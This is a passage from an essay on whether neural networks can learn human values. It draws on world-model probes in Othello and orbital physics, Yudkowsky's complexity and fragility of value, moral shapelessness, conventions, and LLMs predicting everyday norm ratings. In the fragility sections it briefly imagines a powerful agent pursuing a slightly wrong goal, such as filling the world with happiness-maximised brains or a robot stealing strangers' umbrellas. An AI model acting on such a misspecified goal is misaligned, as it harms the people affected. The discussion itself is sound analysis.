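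Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on this game, which they call a lattice, and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. They tested five types of network that had learned to predict moves. The networks' top predictions were legal every time on the lattice and over 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, they tested networks that had never seen the games before the probe. The transformer's scores were as follows.

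| Game | Earlier training on moves | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, five squares | no | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Lattice, five squares | yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | no | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | yes | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves made the transformer better at treating identical states alike on the lattice, but not in Othello, where it also became worse at telling different boards apart. The other four types of network did better than the transformer on the lattice, and all of them did worse as the number of squares increased. In a similar test on orbits, where states are continuous, the transformer made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

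The Othello networks seem to have learned a coarser representation than the full board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the right next moves. In the probe, the networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. A network can predict legal moves using only the distinctions that affect which moves are legal.

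These networks did learn something about the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer that had trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more tiles 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from scratch. Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks, which is some evidence that the probe measures something useful.

The same thing could happen with values. A network that learns to predict whether people will approve of an act needs only the distinctions that change their verdicts in the training data. If people in the data condemn both lies and broken promises, the network can treat them as one thing. This causes no errors until the network meets a case where someone must choose between the two, such as a promise that can be kept only by lying.

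### What it takes to get a force law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the orbit network failed and identifies three assumptions that suit physics but are missing from a standard transformer.

One is **spatial smoothness**, the assumption that nearby positions are alike. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained network's internal representations that matched the true coordinate. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The network's map of space was roughly right overall but badly scrambled in detail, so it lacked the reliable distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

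The map improves with more data and worsens with more bins. In a simpler task with one coordinate, the shortfall in R² was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15 for V bins and D training examples. By that formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem.

But it creates a **stability** problem. A network that predicts many steps ahead uses its own earlier predictions as input, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this buildup by rounding each prediction to an allowed value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training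 set size they tried.

The network now predicted well, but it still didn't use Newton's law. That took a third assumption, **temporal locality**, which limits how far back the network can look. If a planet's coordinate was 10 and is now 12, steady motion would take it to 14. If it reaches 13.9 instead, gravity accounts for the missing 0.1. The two latest positions are enough for this calculation, and a network that sees only those two has little other information to use.

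When Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two positions, its method resembled Newton's, and a simple function could recover the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When they allowed it 100 positions, that R² fell to about 0.9. The network's method then resembled Kepler's, and its activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit, with an R² of about 0.998.

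The network with the long memory also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Training for accuracy therefore may not lead a network to the underlying law, since here accuracy favoured the ellipse. An ellipse is also less useful than the law of gravity if conditions change. If a second star passed nearby, the planet would leave its ellipse, but one could still use the law to predict its path.

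Liu and colleagues had an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues in one respect, because the sun in their data always had the same mass. They also tested whether the network contained a known quantity, not whether it generalised in terms of that quantity. Still, their results suggest that a standard transformer's bias is only partly suited to physics. It learns low orders first, but it has no built-in preference for nearby positions or recent moments, and in this case it didn't acquire enough of one from 20 billion words of orbital data.

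In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added physics in other ways. They trained a network to predict both an orbiting body's positions and its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the network's forecasts, even though they didn't use the angular momentum output. In another experiment, a network estimated the state of a pendulum from two images and then calculated its motion with learned mechanical equations. Over 400 steps, the typical error in the pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians (about 50 to 13 degrees). But they also found that a network can get better at estimating a physical quantity without its long-range forecasts becoming more reliable.

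### Pendulums and videos

A system can act successfully in a simple physical world without an accurate model of it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three leading systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and reach for a target with a jointed arm. The researchers compared each internal model's predictions with what happened, and concluded that none of the systems solved its task by modelling the motion faithfully.

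The systems did worse from images than from exact positions and speeds, partly because they estimated speeds badly. One system still scored well on the pendulum and the pole from images, because the parts that had learned which actions work well made up for its poor internal model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts and left it to plan with the model alone, its performance dropped sharply.

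The evidence from video generators is more mixed. *Phantom* (2026) describes them as imitating particular training examples in unfamiliar situations instead of applying general physical rules. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites tests in which larger models still failed to extend basic mechanics beyond their training data. But it also reports that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the model's own video breaks the same physical laws. In the terms used earlier for values, these models represent something about physics that doesn't fully guide what they do.

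The most recent result is more favourable. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) adapted six video generators to show a hanging object during an earthquake. The models learned a nonlinear law for how the object responds to shaking without being trained on the equations, even though the law's terms made up less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos. But they failed to make the object swing when given only a single starting frame, perhaps partly because one frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving.

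### Testing for norms in the same way

If accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has learned a physical law, it doesn't show that a network has learned people's values either. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that a learner may even learn a simple wrong solution instead of a complex right one, even when the right one fits the data better.

Their argument relies on a theorem about an idealised learner that weights every solution by its probability. With n examples, this learner favours the solution with the smallest value of roughly nℓ + λ ln n, where ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. If the wrong solution's average error is 0.01 higher than the right one's but its λ is 10 lower, the learner favours the wrong solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples. Real training only approximates this learner, so the number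 is an illustration.

An inductive bias probe could help detect such a solution. Vafa and colleagues applied theirs to orbits, lattices and Othello, but the method would also work for a simple social norm. For queuing, the state might be the order in which people arrived. Researchers could write many stories that differ in setting, characters and wording, give each order of arrival a random label, and fine-tune a language model on a few of the stories. If the model has learned to represent queues by order of arrival, it should give stories with the same order the same label, whether they take place in a bakery or at a bus stop.

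The difficulty is choosing the states. Everyone agrees on what makes two Othello boards the same, but people disagree about whether misleading someone by staying silent is the same as lying. A model that treated the two differently would score low on respecting state if the researcher thought they were the same, and high on distinguishing state if the researcher thought they were different. For many values, researchers would have to settle part of the moral question before they could run the test.

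## How complex human values are

Some moral rules are simple enough to write out in full. Suppose a woman walks out of a café with an umbrella from the stand. Whether this is theft depends mainly on who owns the umbrella and whether the owner agreed. The rule is short when stated in terms of ownership and consent, but extremely long when stated in terms of particles or pixels. People who disagree about the complexity of human values often have different terms in mind.

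### The umbrella in physical and social terms

Two films of the café door could match in every pixel but show different cases. In one, the woman bought the umbrella three years ago in another town. In the other, a man bought it and is still drinking his coffee out of view. No network of any size can distinguish the two cases using only the films, because the cases differ in facts about the past and about other places. The rule about theft is therefore not local in physical variables.

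A rule about theft would be complicated to write in terms of particles, even though people are physical and the laws of physics are simple. Each step from the purchase to the present was local: a till printed a receipt, the buyer's brain stored a memory, and a bank's computer changed a number. A complete physical description of both towns would contain these traces. But the rule would have to pick out every arrangement of ink, neurons or magnetised metal that amounts to a purchase, a gift or a loan, and knowing the laws of motion doesn't help with that.

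Human values and physics also have different symmetries. Swapping two identical umbrellas in a stand doesn't change a physicist's predictions about the stand, but it can matter to the owners, who may now take home each other's umbrellas.

In social variables the rule is much simpler. Let t be 1 if she takes the umbrella, b be 1 if it belongs to someone else, and n be 1 if the owner hasn't agreed. Each is 0 otherwise. Then

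theft = t × b × n,

which is a rule of order three. It has a symmetry of its own, because it is the same for any two people and any object. In a town of 1,000 people and 1,000 umbrellas, a table with a separate verdict for every taker, umbrella, owner and answer about consent would have two billion entries. The one product replaces them all. A record of who owns each umbrella takes about 10,000 bits more, but that is information about the town, not about what counts as theft.

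The product is also fairly easy to learn. If each of the three facts holds half the time, independently of the others, one case in eight is theft. Knowing that the umbrella belongs to someone else raises the probability to a quarter, and also knowing that the owner hasn't agreed raises it to a half. Each fact helps on its own, as in a staircase function but not in parity. Recoding the facts as +1 and −1 turns the product into a sum of eight equally large terms: a constant, the three single facts, the three products of two facts, and the product of all three. Danhofer and colleagues cite a method that learns a sum of s such terms over n recorded facts from about s²n examples, ignoring constant factors. With 100 recorded facts, that is about 6,400 examples.

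The rule is simple when stated in terms of ownership and consent, but not when stated in terms of physics. If the data leave out ownership and consent, the remaining pattern will look complicated, just as the neighbours' use of umbrellas looks complicated to someone who hasn't seen the weather forecast.

Even the product of three is a simplification. Taking the wrong umbrella by mistake isn't theft, and neither is taking one that its owner threw away. Few people would blame someone who grabbed a stranger's umbrella to pull a child out of a canal. Those who think values are highly complex expect the list of such conditions to be very long.

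### Many values, evolved by accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, is the best-known defender of this view. *Complexity of value* divides the case for it into three premises: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

Intrinsic complexity means that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The article's evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list could be shortened if some items were only means to others, for instance if people wanted freedom only because it makes them happy. The article tests this with a thought experiment about a very powerful agent that wants only happiness. A weak agent with this goal might give people more freedom to make them a little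 happier, but a powerful one would produce vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If that outcome seems terrible, we value freedom as more than a means to happiness.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains how evolution could have produced such a list. Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of copies of a gene that survive. But an ancestral animal couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would help it have young the following summer, so animals evolved a liking for fat itself. Likings for sex, allies and exploration evolved in the same way. When humans later became able to plan, they planned to get the things they liked rather than to spread their genes, and so they invented contraception.

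This suggests the objection that the criterion is short even if the list is long. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's work, one commenter compares human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which scored positions with a formula of 8,000 parts. If engineers lost the formula, they could build an equally good one by aiming to win at chess. Another commenter replies that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those 8,000 parts for their own sake, and didn't care about winning, losing them would be a disaster for it. The reply seems right about people, who would not accept efficient gene-copying in place of friendship, so values can have a simple origin and still take a long time to describe.

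A short program could in principle specify human values by re-running the process that produced them. *Complexity of value* excludes this approach by defining the thesis to cover only practical and acceptable methods. Re-running evolution would take an absurd amount of computing, and it would create and discard whole species of conscious beings. The restriction makes the thesis more sensible, but it also means the thesis is no longer strictly a claim about Kolmogorov complexity.

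If human values are incompressible, attempts to reduce them to one elegant principle will fail. The argument that they are incompressible rests partly on the count given earlier, which shows that most strings can barely be compressed. But the same count applies to tables of planetary positions, which must have looked like long lists of independent facts until Kepler and Newton found short rules for them.

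Failed attempts to reduce human values to a single principle are evidence that those values are complex. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to finding ever shorter descriptions of what one perceives. Neither proposal has won general agreement.

However, a rule that doesn't fit on a page may still be simple by the standards of neural networks. Yudkowsky's illustrations use a specification of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. By the square-root bound given earlier, about 1.1 million examples are enough for 99% confidence that a rule of this length will do at most five percentage points worse on new cases than on the training examples. Nobody has measured how long a specification of human values would actually be, but even one a thousand times longer than Yudkowsky's would be far shorter than the list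 of a large language model's parameters.

A commenter on the article doubts that the exact degree of complexity matters, arguing that people plainly can't write down what they want with enough confidence to commit to it forever. The reply is that complexity matters even for small requests. If "paint all the cars pink" has many unstated conditions, such as not filling the galaxy with pink cars, then even a system that only carries out instructions needs to know a good deal about what people value.

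### Fragility

The complexity of human values matters more if the fragility premise is true, because a nearly correct specification could then give a much worse result than a correct one. *Complexity of value* suggests that an agent with 950 of a specification's 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value. Another article of the same name compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

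The main example in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* is boredom. An agent with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. One that lacked only the value we place on conscious experience might fill the future with discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy.

Boredom is useful because it pushes creatures to try new things and find better options. Yudkowsky argues that this benefit supports only a limited amount of exploration, so a successful agent might not have human-like boredom. Suppose someone who cares only about the food will eat out on 1,000 evenings in a town with 20 restaurants. They might try each restaurant once, then go to the best one on the other 980 evenings. Most people would still want some variety after finding the best one.

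One commenter on the essay estimates that evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might have something like human boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. Another commenter fairly objects that these estimates come without arguments. They still bear on complexity, because a value that evolution nearly always produces adds little to the description of a world where evolution happens.

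A more serious objection is that fragility depends on power as well as on values. One commenter accepts that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would probably make the universe dull, but argues that this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all others. If many agents competed, none could push its mistakes to the extreme.

The umbrella example shows why pursuing a goal is more demanding than predicting a judgment. Suppose 1,000 umbrellas left the café, of which owners took 950, friends borrowed 30 with permission and thieves took 20. A rule that never classes anything as theft is right 98% of the time. Now suppose a robot relies on that rule while fetching umbrellas for people caught in the rain, and always takes the nearest one. If 90% of the nearest umbrellas belong to strangers who haven't agreed, then 90% of the robot's trips are thefts, and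 the rule misses all of them because it ignores ownership and permission.

*Complexity of value* adds that the training examples may not settle every part of a specification. If nobody in the records had borrowed an umbrella, no example would show whether consent matters. If the data leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes open, about 10¹²⁰ specifications fit equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. The same difficulty arises in learning about the physical world, as it did for the network that predicted orbits without finding the law of gravity.

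### Shapelessness

Some philosophers go further and suspect that the things a moral word covers share no pattern that can be described without moral terms.

In 1981, John McDowell raised the possibility that the things a moral word applies to share no pattern that someone could see without understanding the word. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. McDowell started from supervenience, the widely accepted idea that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. As Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell pointed out that supervenience doesn't guarantee such a pattern. Someone who didn't understand a moral word could have a list, in non-moral terms, of everything it applies to and still not see why those things belong together.

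The philosopher Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, sees no way to say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. In her examples, it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a friend off a guest list by mistake, but a painful spinal tap usually isn't cruel.

In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Debbie Roberts (2011) discusses "thick" concepts such as cruelty and courage, which both describe and evaluate. She argues that anyone who thinks the description and evaluation are inseparable must accept that such concepts are shapeless. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, she also doubts that outsiders could learn to copy a community's use of a moral word without engaging with the evaluations behind it. Her doubt is close to a prediction about neural networks, but a language model is an unusual outsider because its training text is full of people's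 evaluations.

If 30 yes/no facts determine a moral verdict, supervenience guarantees only that a table of about a billion rows would get every case right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides agree that such a table is not a set of moral principles, partly because it includes so much irrelevant detail and explains nothing. In the most extreme version of shapelessness, no rule would be shorter than the table, and a learner could not use the rows it had seen to predict the others, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

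Väyrynen gives two reasons not to expect this. One is that the examples support only a weak form of shapelessness, in which the *meaning* of "cruel" doesn't include a non-evaluative pattern. A network could still find a pattern that isn't part of the meaning. In the strong form, even a full investigation would find no non-evaluative pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong form in the literature, and the most he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know.

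The other reason is that the same thing happens with words that have nothing to do with values. Philosophers have great trouble defining "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and "painful" is no easier. Biologists can't define some body parts by a list of genes, because those parts develop normally even without a gene that usually helps to build them. This seems to me decisive for the comparison with the physical world, because networks recognise horses very well. The difficulty of defining "cruel" in other words therefore need not prevent a network from learning it.

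No physical feature distinguishes stolen umbrellas from other umbrellas, but they have an obvious pattern in terms of ownership and consent, since each was taken without its owner's consent. A learner can use these variables as long as it can infer them from its data, even if ownership is itself partly evaluative because it concerns who has a right to what.

### Learning moral words from finitely many cases

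In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the cases a moral word such as "right" applies to share a descriptive pattern. People learn the word from a finite number of cases, then apply it to new ones. Without such a pattern, it would be hard to explain how they know which new cases the word fits.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out how closely moral verdicts follow the descriptive facts. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

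The argument is in effect the no-free-lunch theorem applied to people, and it is a strong objection to the most extreme form of shapelessness. It doesn't show that the pattern is short, or that a learner without human biases could find it. A second argument from the same source is that a word must apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this second argument.

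Their main opponents are particularists, who deny that moral judgment depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent of them, sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Its central claim, the holism of reasons, is that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, the fact that an umbrella belongs to a stranger is normally a reason not to take it, but might be a reason to take it if he is about to hit someone with it.

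Holism rules out first-order rules, which add up a fixed weight for each fact, but not higher-order rules. One of Dancy's examples has order two. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The right belief is a parity of two variables, how the thing looks and whether the person has taken the drug.

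Parity is hard to learn when every variable is equally likely to take either value. But if only one person in 100 has taken the drug, a learner that trusts appearances is right 99% of the time and can pick up the exception later. Danhofer and colleagues mention a more general result for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions. These trees have a staircase structure if each fact has its own randomly chosen frequency and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which means around ten questions for 1,000 facts. Moral rules with exceptions to exceptions may therefore be easier to learn from realistic data than a comparison with pure parity suggests.

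Generalists, who defend moral principles, can respond to holism by adding the exceptions to their principles. For example, a promise gives a reason to act if the act isn't immoral, nobody forced the person to promise, and so on. Dancy objects that the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise, so the longer principle no longer states a reason and only guarantees that its conditions contain one. This objection matters for explaining morality, but a learner needs only the guarantee to make predictions.

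Particularists still have to explain how anyone learns from experience. Dancy compares understanding cruelty to knowing how to use the word "and". People say "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and, to a child who is out of bed, "And what do you think you are doing?" Dancy thinks these uses share no core meaning, yet competent speakers understand them all. Similarly, experience teaches people what kind of difference cruelty *can* make to a case, not what difference it must make. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that people can learn moral concepts from instances that don't share the kind of similarity only a generalist would accept.

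The comparison is encouraging for machine learning, whether or not it supports particularism. Language models learned to use "and" fluently from examples. If moral competence is similar, the lack of a core meaning is no obstacle to learning it.

A trained network also shows how both sides could be partly right. It produces a verdict on every case it receives using a finite number of parameters, so its verdicts all follow from a finite rule, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But that rule may consist of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, which would make it useless as a moral principle. A particularist could add that having such a rule doesn't guarantee correct verdicts in cases unlike the network's training examples.

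### Quick judgments and ciphers

Another argument for limited complexity is that people make moral judgments quickly, which suggests that these judgments are efficiently computable and that a deep network of manageable size can express them. A witness who knows that the umbrella belongs to the man inside needs about a second to judge that the woman shouldn't have taken it. Neurons take at least about a millisecond to respond, and usually several, so the judgment can involve a chain of at most about a thousand steps.

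The judgment is quick partly because the witness already knows most of the relevant facts. Establishing whose umbrella it is takes much longer, and courts can spend years on harder questions of ownership. This weakens the argument only a little, because courts also finish in a limited time. A more technical problem is that "efficiently computable" describes how running time grows as inputs get longer, and human brains are all roughly the same size. Strictly, the argument supports only the claim that something about as large as a brain, or all the brains in a court together, can compute the verdicts. This still rules out a table with a row for every possible situation.

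A function can have a short program, run quickly and be determined by a few examples without being learnable. Suppose a village takes its moral verdicts from a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. The villagers write each situation as a number, encrypt it, and approve of the act if the last binary digit of the result is 1. The program is short and runs in well under a millisecond. Each verdict eliminates about half of the remaining keys, so 150 verdicts would almost certainly leave only the right one.

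There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a computer that tested a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. For a good cipher, no known method finds the key fast enough to be practical. Until a learner finds it, its guesses about the next verdict are no better than chance. The village's values can be described briefly, computed quickly and fixed by a small number of examples, yet no practical learner could acquire them. The 1986 theorem on small circuits that Danhofer and colleagues cite applies whatever form a learner's rules take, so a different kind of network wouldn't avoid the problem.

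That theorem concerns the worst case, and real moral judgments don't behave like a cipher. Changing the umbrella from black to blue changes the villagers' verdict half the time, but ordinary people's verdicts stay the same. Children also learn moral words, which they couldn't do if the verdicts looked random without a key. The computability argument shows only that a network of feasible size can hold the function. The pattern argument is also needed, to show that at least one kind of learner can find it.

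However, children may have an advantage that networks lack. If evolution gave them the right inductive bias, they are in effect born with part of what they would otherwise have to learn. Their success shows that humans can learn human values, but not whether a network can get the same help from what people write.

### Complexity from scratch and complexity given a world model

Yudkowsky's first two premises are mainly about complexity from scratch, K(V). *Complexity of value* defines its thesis in terms of an AI that can't look at humans again once its builders finish it, so the AI's values would have to include every accident of human evolution. But an accurate world model already contains many of those accidents, so K(V|W), the complexity of values given a world model, can be small even if K(V) is large.

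The example of trees in John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* shows that a messy origin is weak evidence against a simple representation. Trees, like human values, are messy products of evolution, and a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains them without indicating which molecules make up a tree. Yet networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" simply, for example as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth thinks that trees are a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would find useful. His personal estimate is a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will end up with a simple representation of human values too.

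Fragility is relevant to both kinds of complexity because it concerns how exact a specification must be, not how long it is. On the imaginary island, a specification with one wrong bit could select what Ana says instead of what she would endorse after long thought.

Strong shapelessness would make K(V|W) large for a world model that uses only physical terms. It would matter much less for a model that learned from human speech, because predicting what people will call cruel already requires some representation of cruelty. The pattern argument also concerns complexity given a world model, since children know a lot about objects and people before they learn the word "wrong". The computability argument gives a very loose upper limit on complexity from scratch, which is the length of a description of a brain and its inputs.

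A model of the café in terms of particles can't be used to identify the theft of an umbrella without a definition of ownership and consent, and nobody knows how long that definition would be. But a model that predicts who will shout when an umbrella leaves the stand probably represents both already. If it represents 1,000 social facts, specifying the three needed to identify a theft takes about 27 bits, plus a short instruction to multiply them.

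## How learnable social conventions are

Nearly every society has some rule against taking other people's property, but the side of the road people drive on varies by country. People drive on the left in Japan and on the right in France, and neither choice is better. A learner could know everything about engines, tarmac and human reaction times and still have no reason to expect Japanese drivers to keep left.

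### Rules that could have been otherwise

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such rules in his 1969 book *Convention*. It starts from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and can achieve this in more than one good way. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, but not if they choose differently. In one of Lewis's examples, a telephone call cuts out, and one person needs to ring back while the other waits.

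On this account, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if almost everyone follows it, almost everyone expects others to follow it, and each person prefers to follow it as long as others do. There must also be another regularity that would have solved the same problem if everyone had followed it instead.

The laws of mechanics can't determine which side of the road people use. These laws work the same way in a mirror, so the mirror image of any workable traffic system would also work. Symmetry usually makes physics easier to learn, but here it makes the convention impossible to deduce from physics. The convention depends on the history of a place, and a learner has to get it from people or from things they have made, such as road signs.

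Conventions can be learned from little data. Which side of the road a country drives on takes one bit to specify, and because almost everyone follows the rule, watching a single car is nearly enough to discover it. By comparison, a learner who finds out that Ana likes quiet streets learns little about her neighbour's preferences. But the learner still has to observe the convention, and knowing some arbitrary conventions may not help it learn others, although real ones are often related. For example, countries that share a land border usually drive on the same side.

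Many everyday norms are only partly conventional. The rule against shouting in a library isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because someone may want to shout even if everyone else is quiet. It also has a practical purpose, because quiet helps readers everywhere. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked Americans how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable 37 everyday behaviours are. An index of these four ratings explained 62% of the differences in how appropriate people found the behaviours overall. A learner that understands noise, crowding and hostility could therefore guess a good part of everyday norms before learning any local rules. Hostility matters most, since aggressiveness correlated at −0.71 with appropriateness, compared with −0.36 for loudness. Recognising aggression, however, already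 takes some understanding of people.

### What survives being learned

A convention can be arbitrary without being complicated. People have to learn each one from a limited number of examples, and if newcomers can't learn it, it changes or dies out. The conventions that exist today are therefore ones that humans, at least, can learn.

Researchers study this process through iterated learning, in which each person learns a behaviour from someone who learned it in the same way. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes a well-known experiment that Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith ran in 2008. They invented random words for 27 moving objects, which came in three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A volunteer studied the words for about half of the objects and then typed words for all 27. The next volunteer learned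 from those answers, and each chain ran for ten volunteers.

The languages became much easier to learn, partly because they lost words. In one chain, five words ended up covering all 27 objects, which made the language easy to pass on but poor for telling objects apart. In a second experiment, whenever a volunteer had used one word for several objects, the researchers included only one of those objects in the next volunteer's lessons. The languages then developed words with meaningful parts. In one chain, the beginning of a word indicated the object's colour and the end indicated its movement.

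A random language for these objects needs 27 separate words, but a language with one syllable for each colour, shape and movement needs only nine syllables. The regular language is also close to a first-order rule, since each feature of the object contributes its own part of the word. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* attributes the change from random to regular languages to the bottleneck between generations. Learners get only a sample of the language and can work out the missing words only if it has regular parts, so a random language doesn't survive. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, a review of this research, predicts that the same process will make any culturally transmitted system more learnable over time.

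People also seem to learn moral rules from very few cases. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues asked why people so often think a rule forbids causing something but not letting it happen. They gave volunteers a few examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked what else would break it. Volunteers tended to conclude that the rule covered only actions if every example was an action, but they inferred a wider rule if some examples involved people letting the thing happen.

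Inferring the narrow rule from examples that all fit it is good statistical reasoning. Suppose a toy can end up on the wrong classroom shelf in 20 ways, ten where a pupil puts it there and ten where a pupil leaves it there. If the rule forbids all 20, three randomly chosen violations have a one in eight chance of all involving putting. If it forbids only putting, all three must involve putting. Three such examples therefore raise the odds in favour of the narrow rule eightfold.

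However, these findings are about human learners, and what is easy for people need not be easy for networks. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that a chain of idealised learners, each learning from the one before, eventually reflects the learners' initial bias and not the language it started with. The proof assumes that learners choose each rule with the probability they assign to it after seeing the data. If their bias gives one of two conventions a probability of 80%, about 80% of chains will eventually have that convention, whatever they began with. So conventions come to fit the learners who pass them on, who until very recently were all human.

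Human learners also get help that a network trained on text does not. They see people wince, they get told off, and they want many of the same things as their teachers. The inference that Nichols and colleagues describe also assumes that the examples are typical breaches of the rule, but people tend to write about striking ones.

Still, the mismatch can't be too severe, because language itself is a set of conventions that evolved to suit human learners, and neural networks now use it fluently. Experiments would need to test whether this extends to norms of behaviour.

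### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The most direct test uses ratings that Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova collected. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario's average rating serves as a measure of the norm.

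Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked language models to estimate these averages. They asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged its answers. Estimates from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, explained 89% of the variance in the human averages and were closer to those averages than the answers of any of the 555 people. The researchers then tested three models from later in 2025. They also repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded, because people could give only whole numbers.

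| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) despite its larger average error. It was better at ranking scenarios by how appropriate people find them, but worse at placing them on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%, and many of its answers clustered at a few values, such as 6.75 and 7.85.

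The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the models predicted the average rating while people gave their own view. A woman who thinks dancing in a lift is fine, but knows that most people disagree, is counted as inaccurate if she answers honestly. With about 40 ratings per scenario, the averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, even if everyone knows exactly what the average is.

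Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting what they take the shared norm to be. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) provides a better test because it gave people and models the same task. In that study, 320 people and six language models all estimated the average ratings of the 555 scenarios. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if every behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average.

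The models in the 2025 study made similar mistakes, with correlations between different models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the cinema and overestimated how acceptable they find kissing there. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 went lower still. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate was also too low, while GPT-5's was too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymn books and scripture, while the models took the phrase to mean private reading during a service. If so, the error is as much about the meaning of the phrase as about the norm.

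Combining models helps less because they make similar errors. The average correlation between the four models' errors is about 0.49. If their errors are equally large, averaging all four models cuts the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if the errors were unrelated. People's errors are much less alike, so averaging many people's estimates helps a great deal. The best results in the 2026 study came from combining people with models. The models probably share errors because they have something else in common, such as the text they learned from or a similar inductive bias.

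### How far norms add up

The same grid can show what order of rule everyday norms require. A first-order rule gives each behaviour and each situation its own score, and adds them:

rating = average + behaviour + situation.

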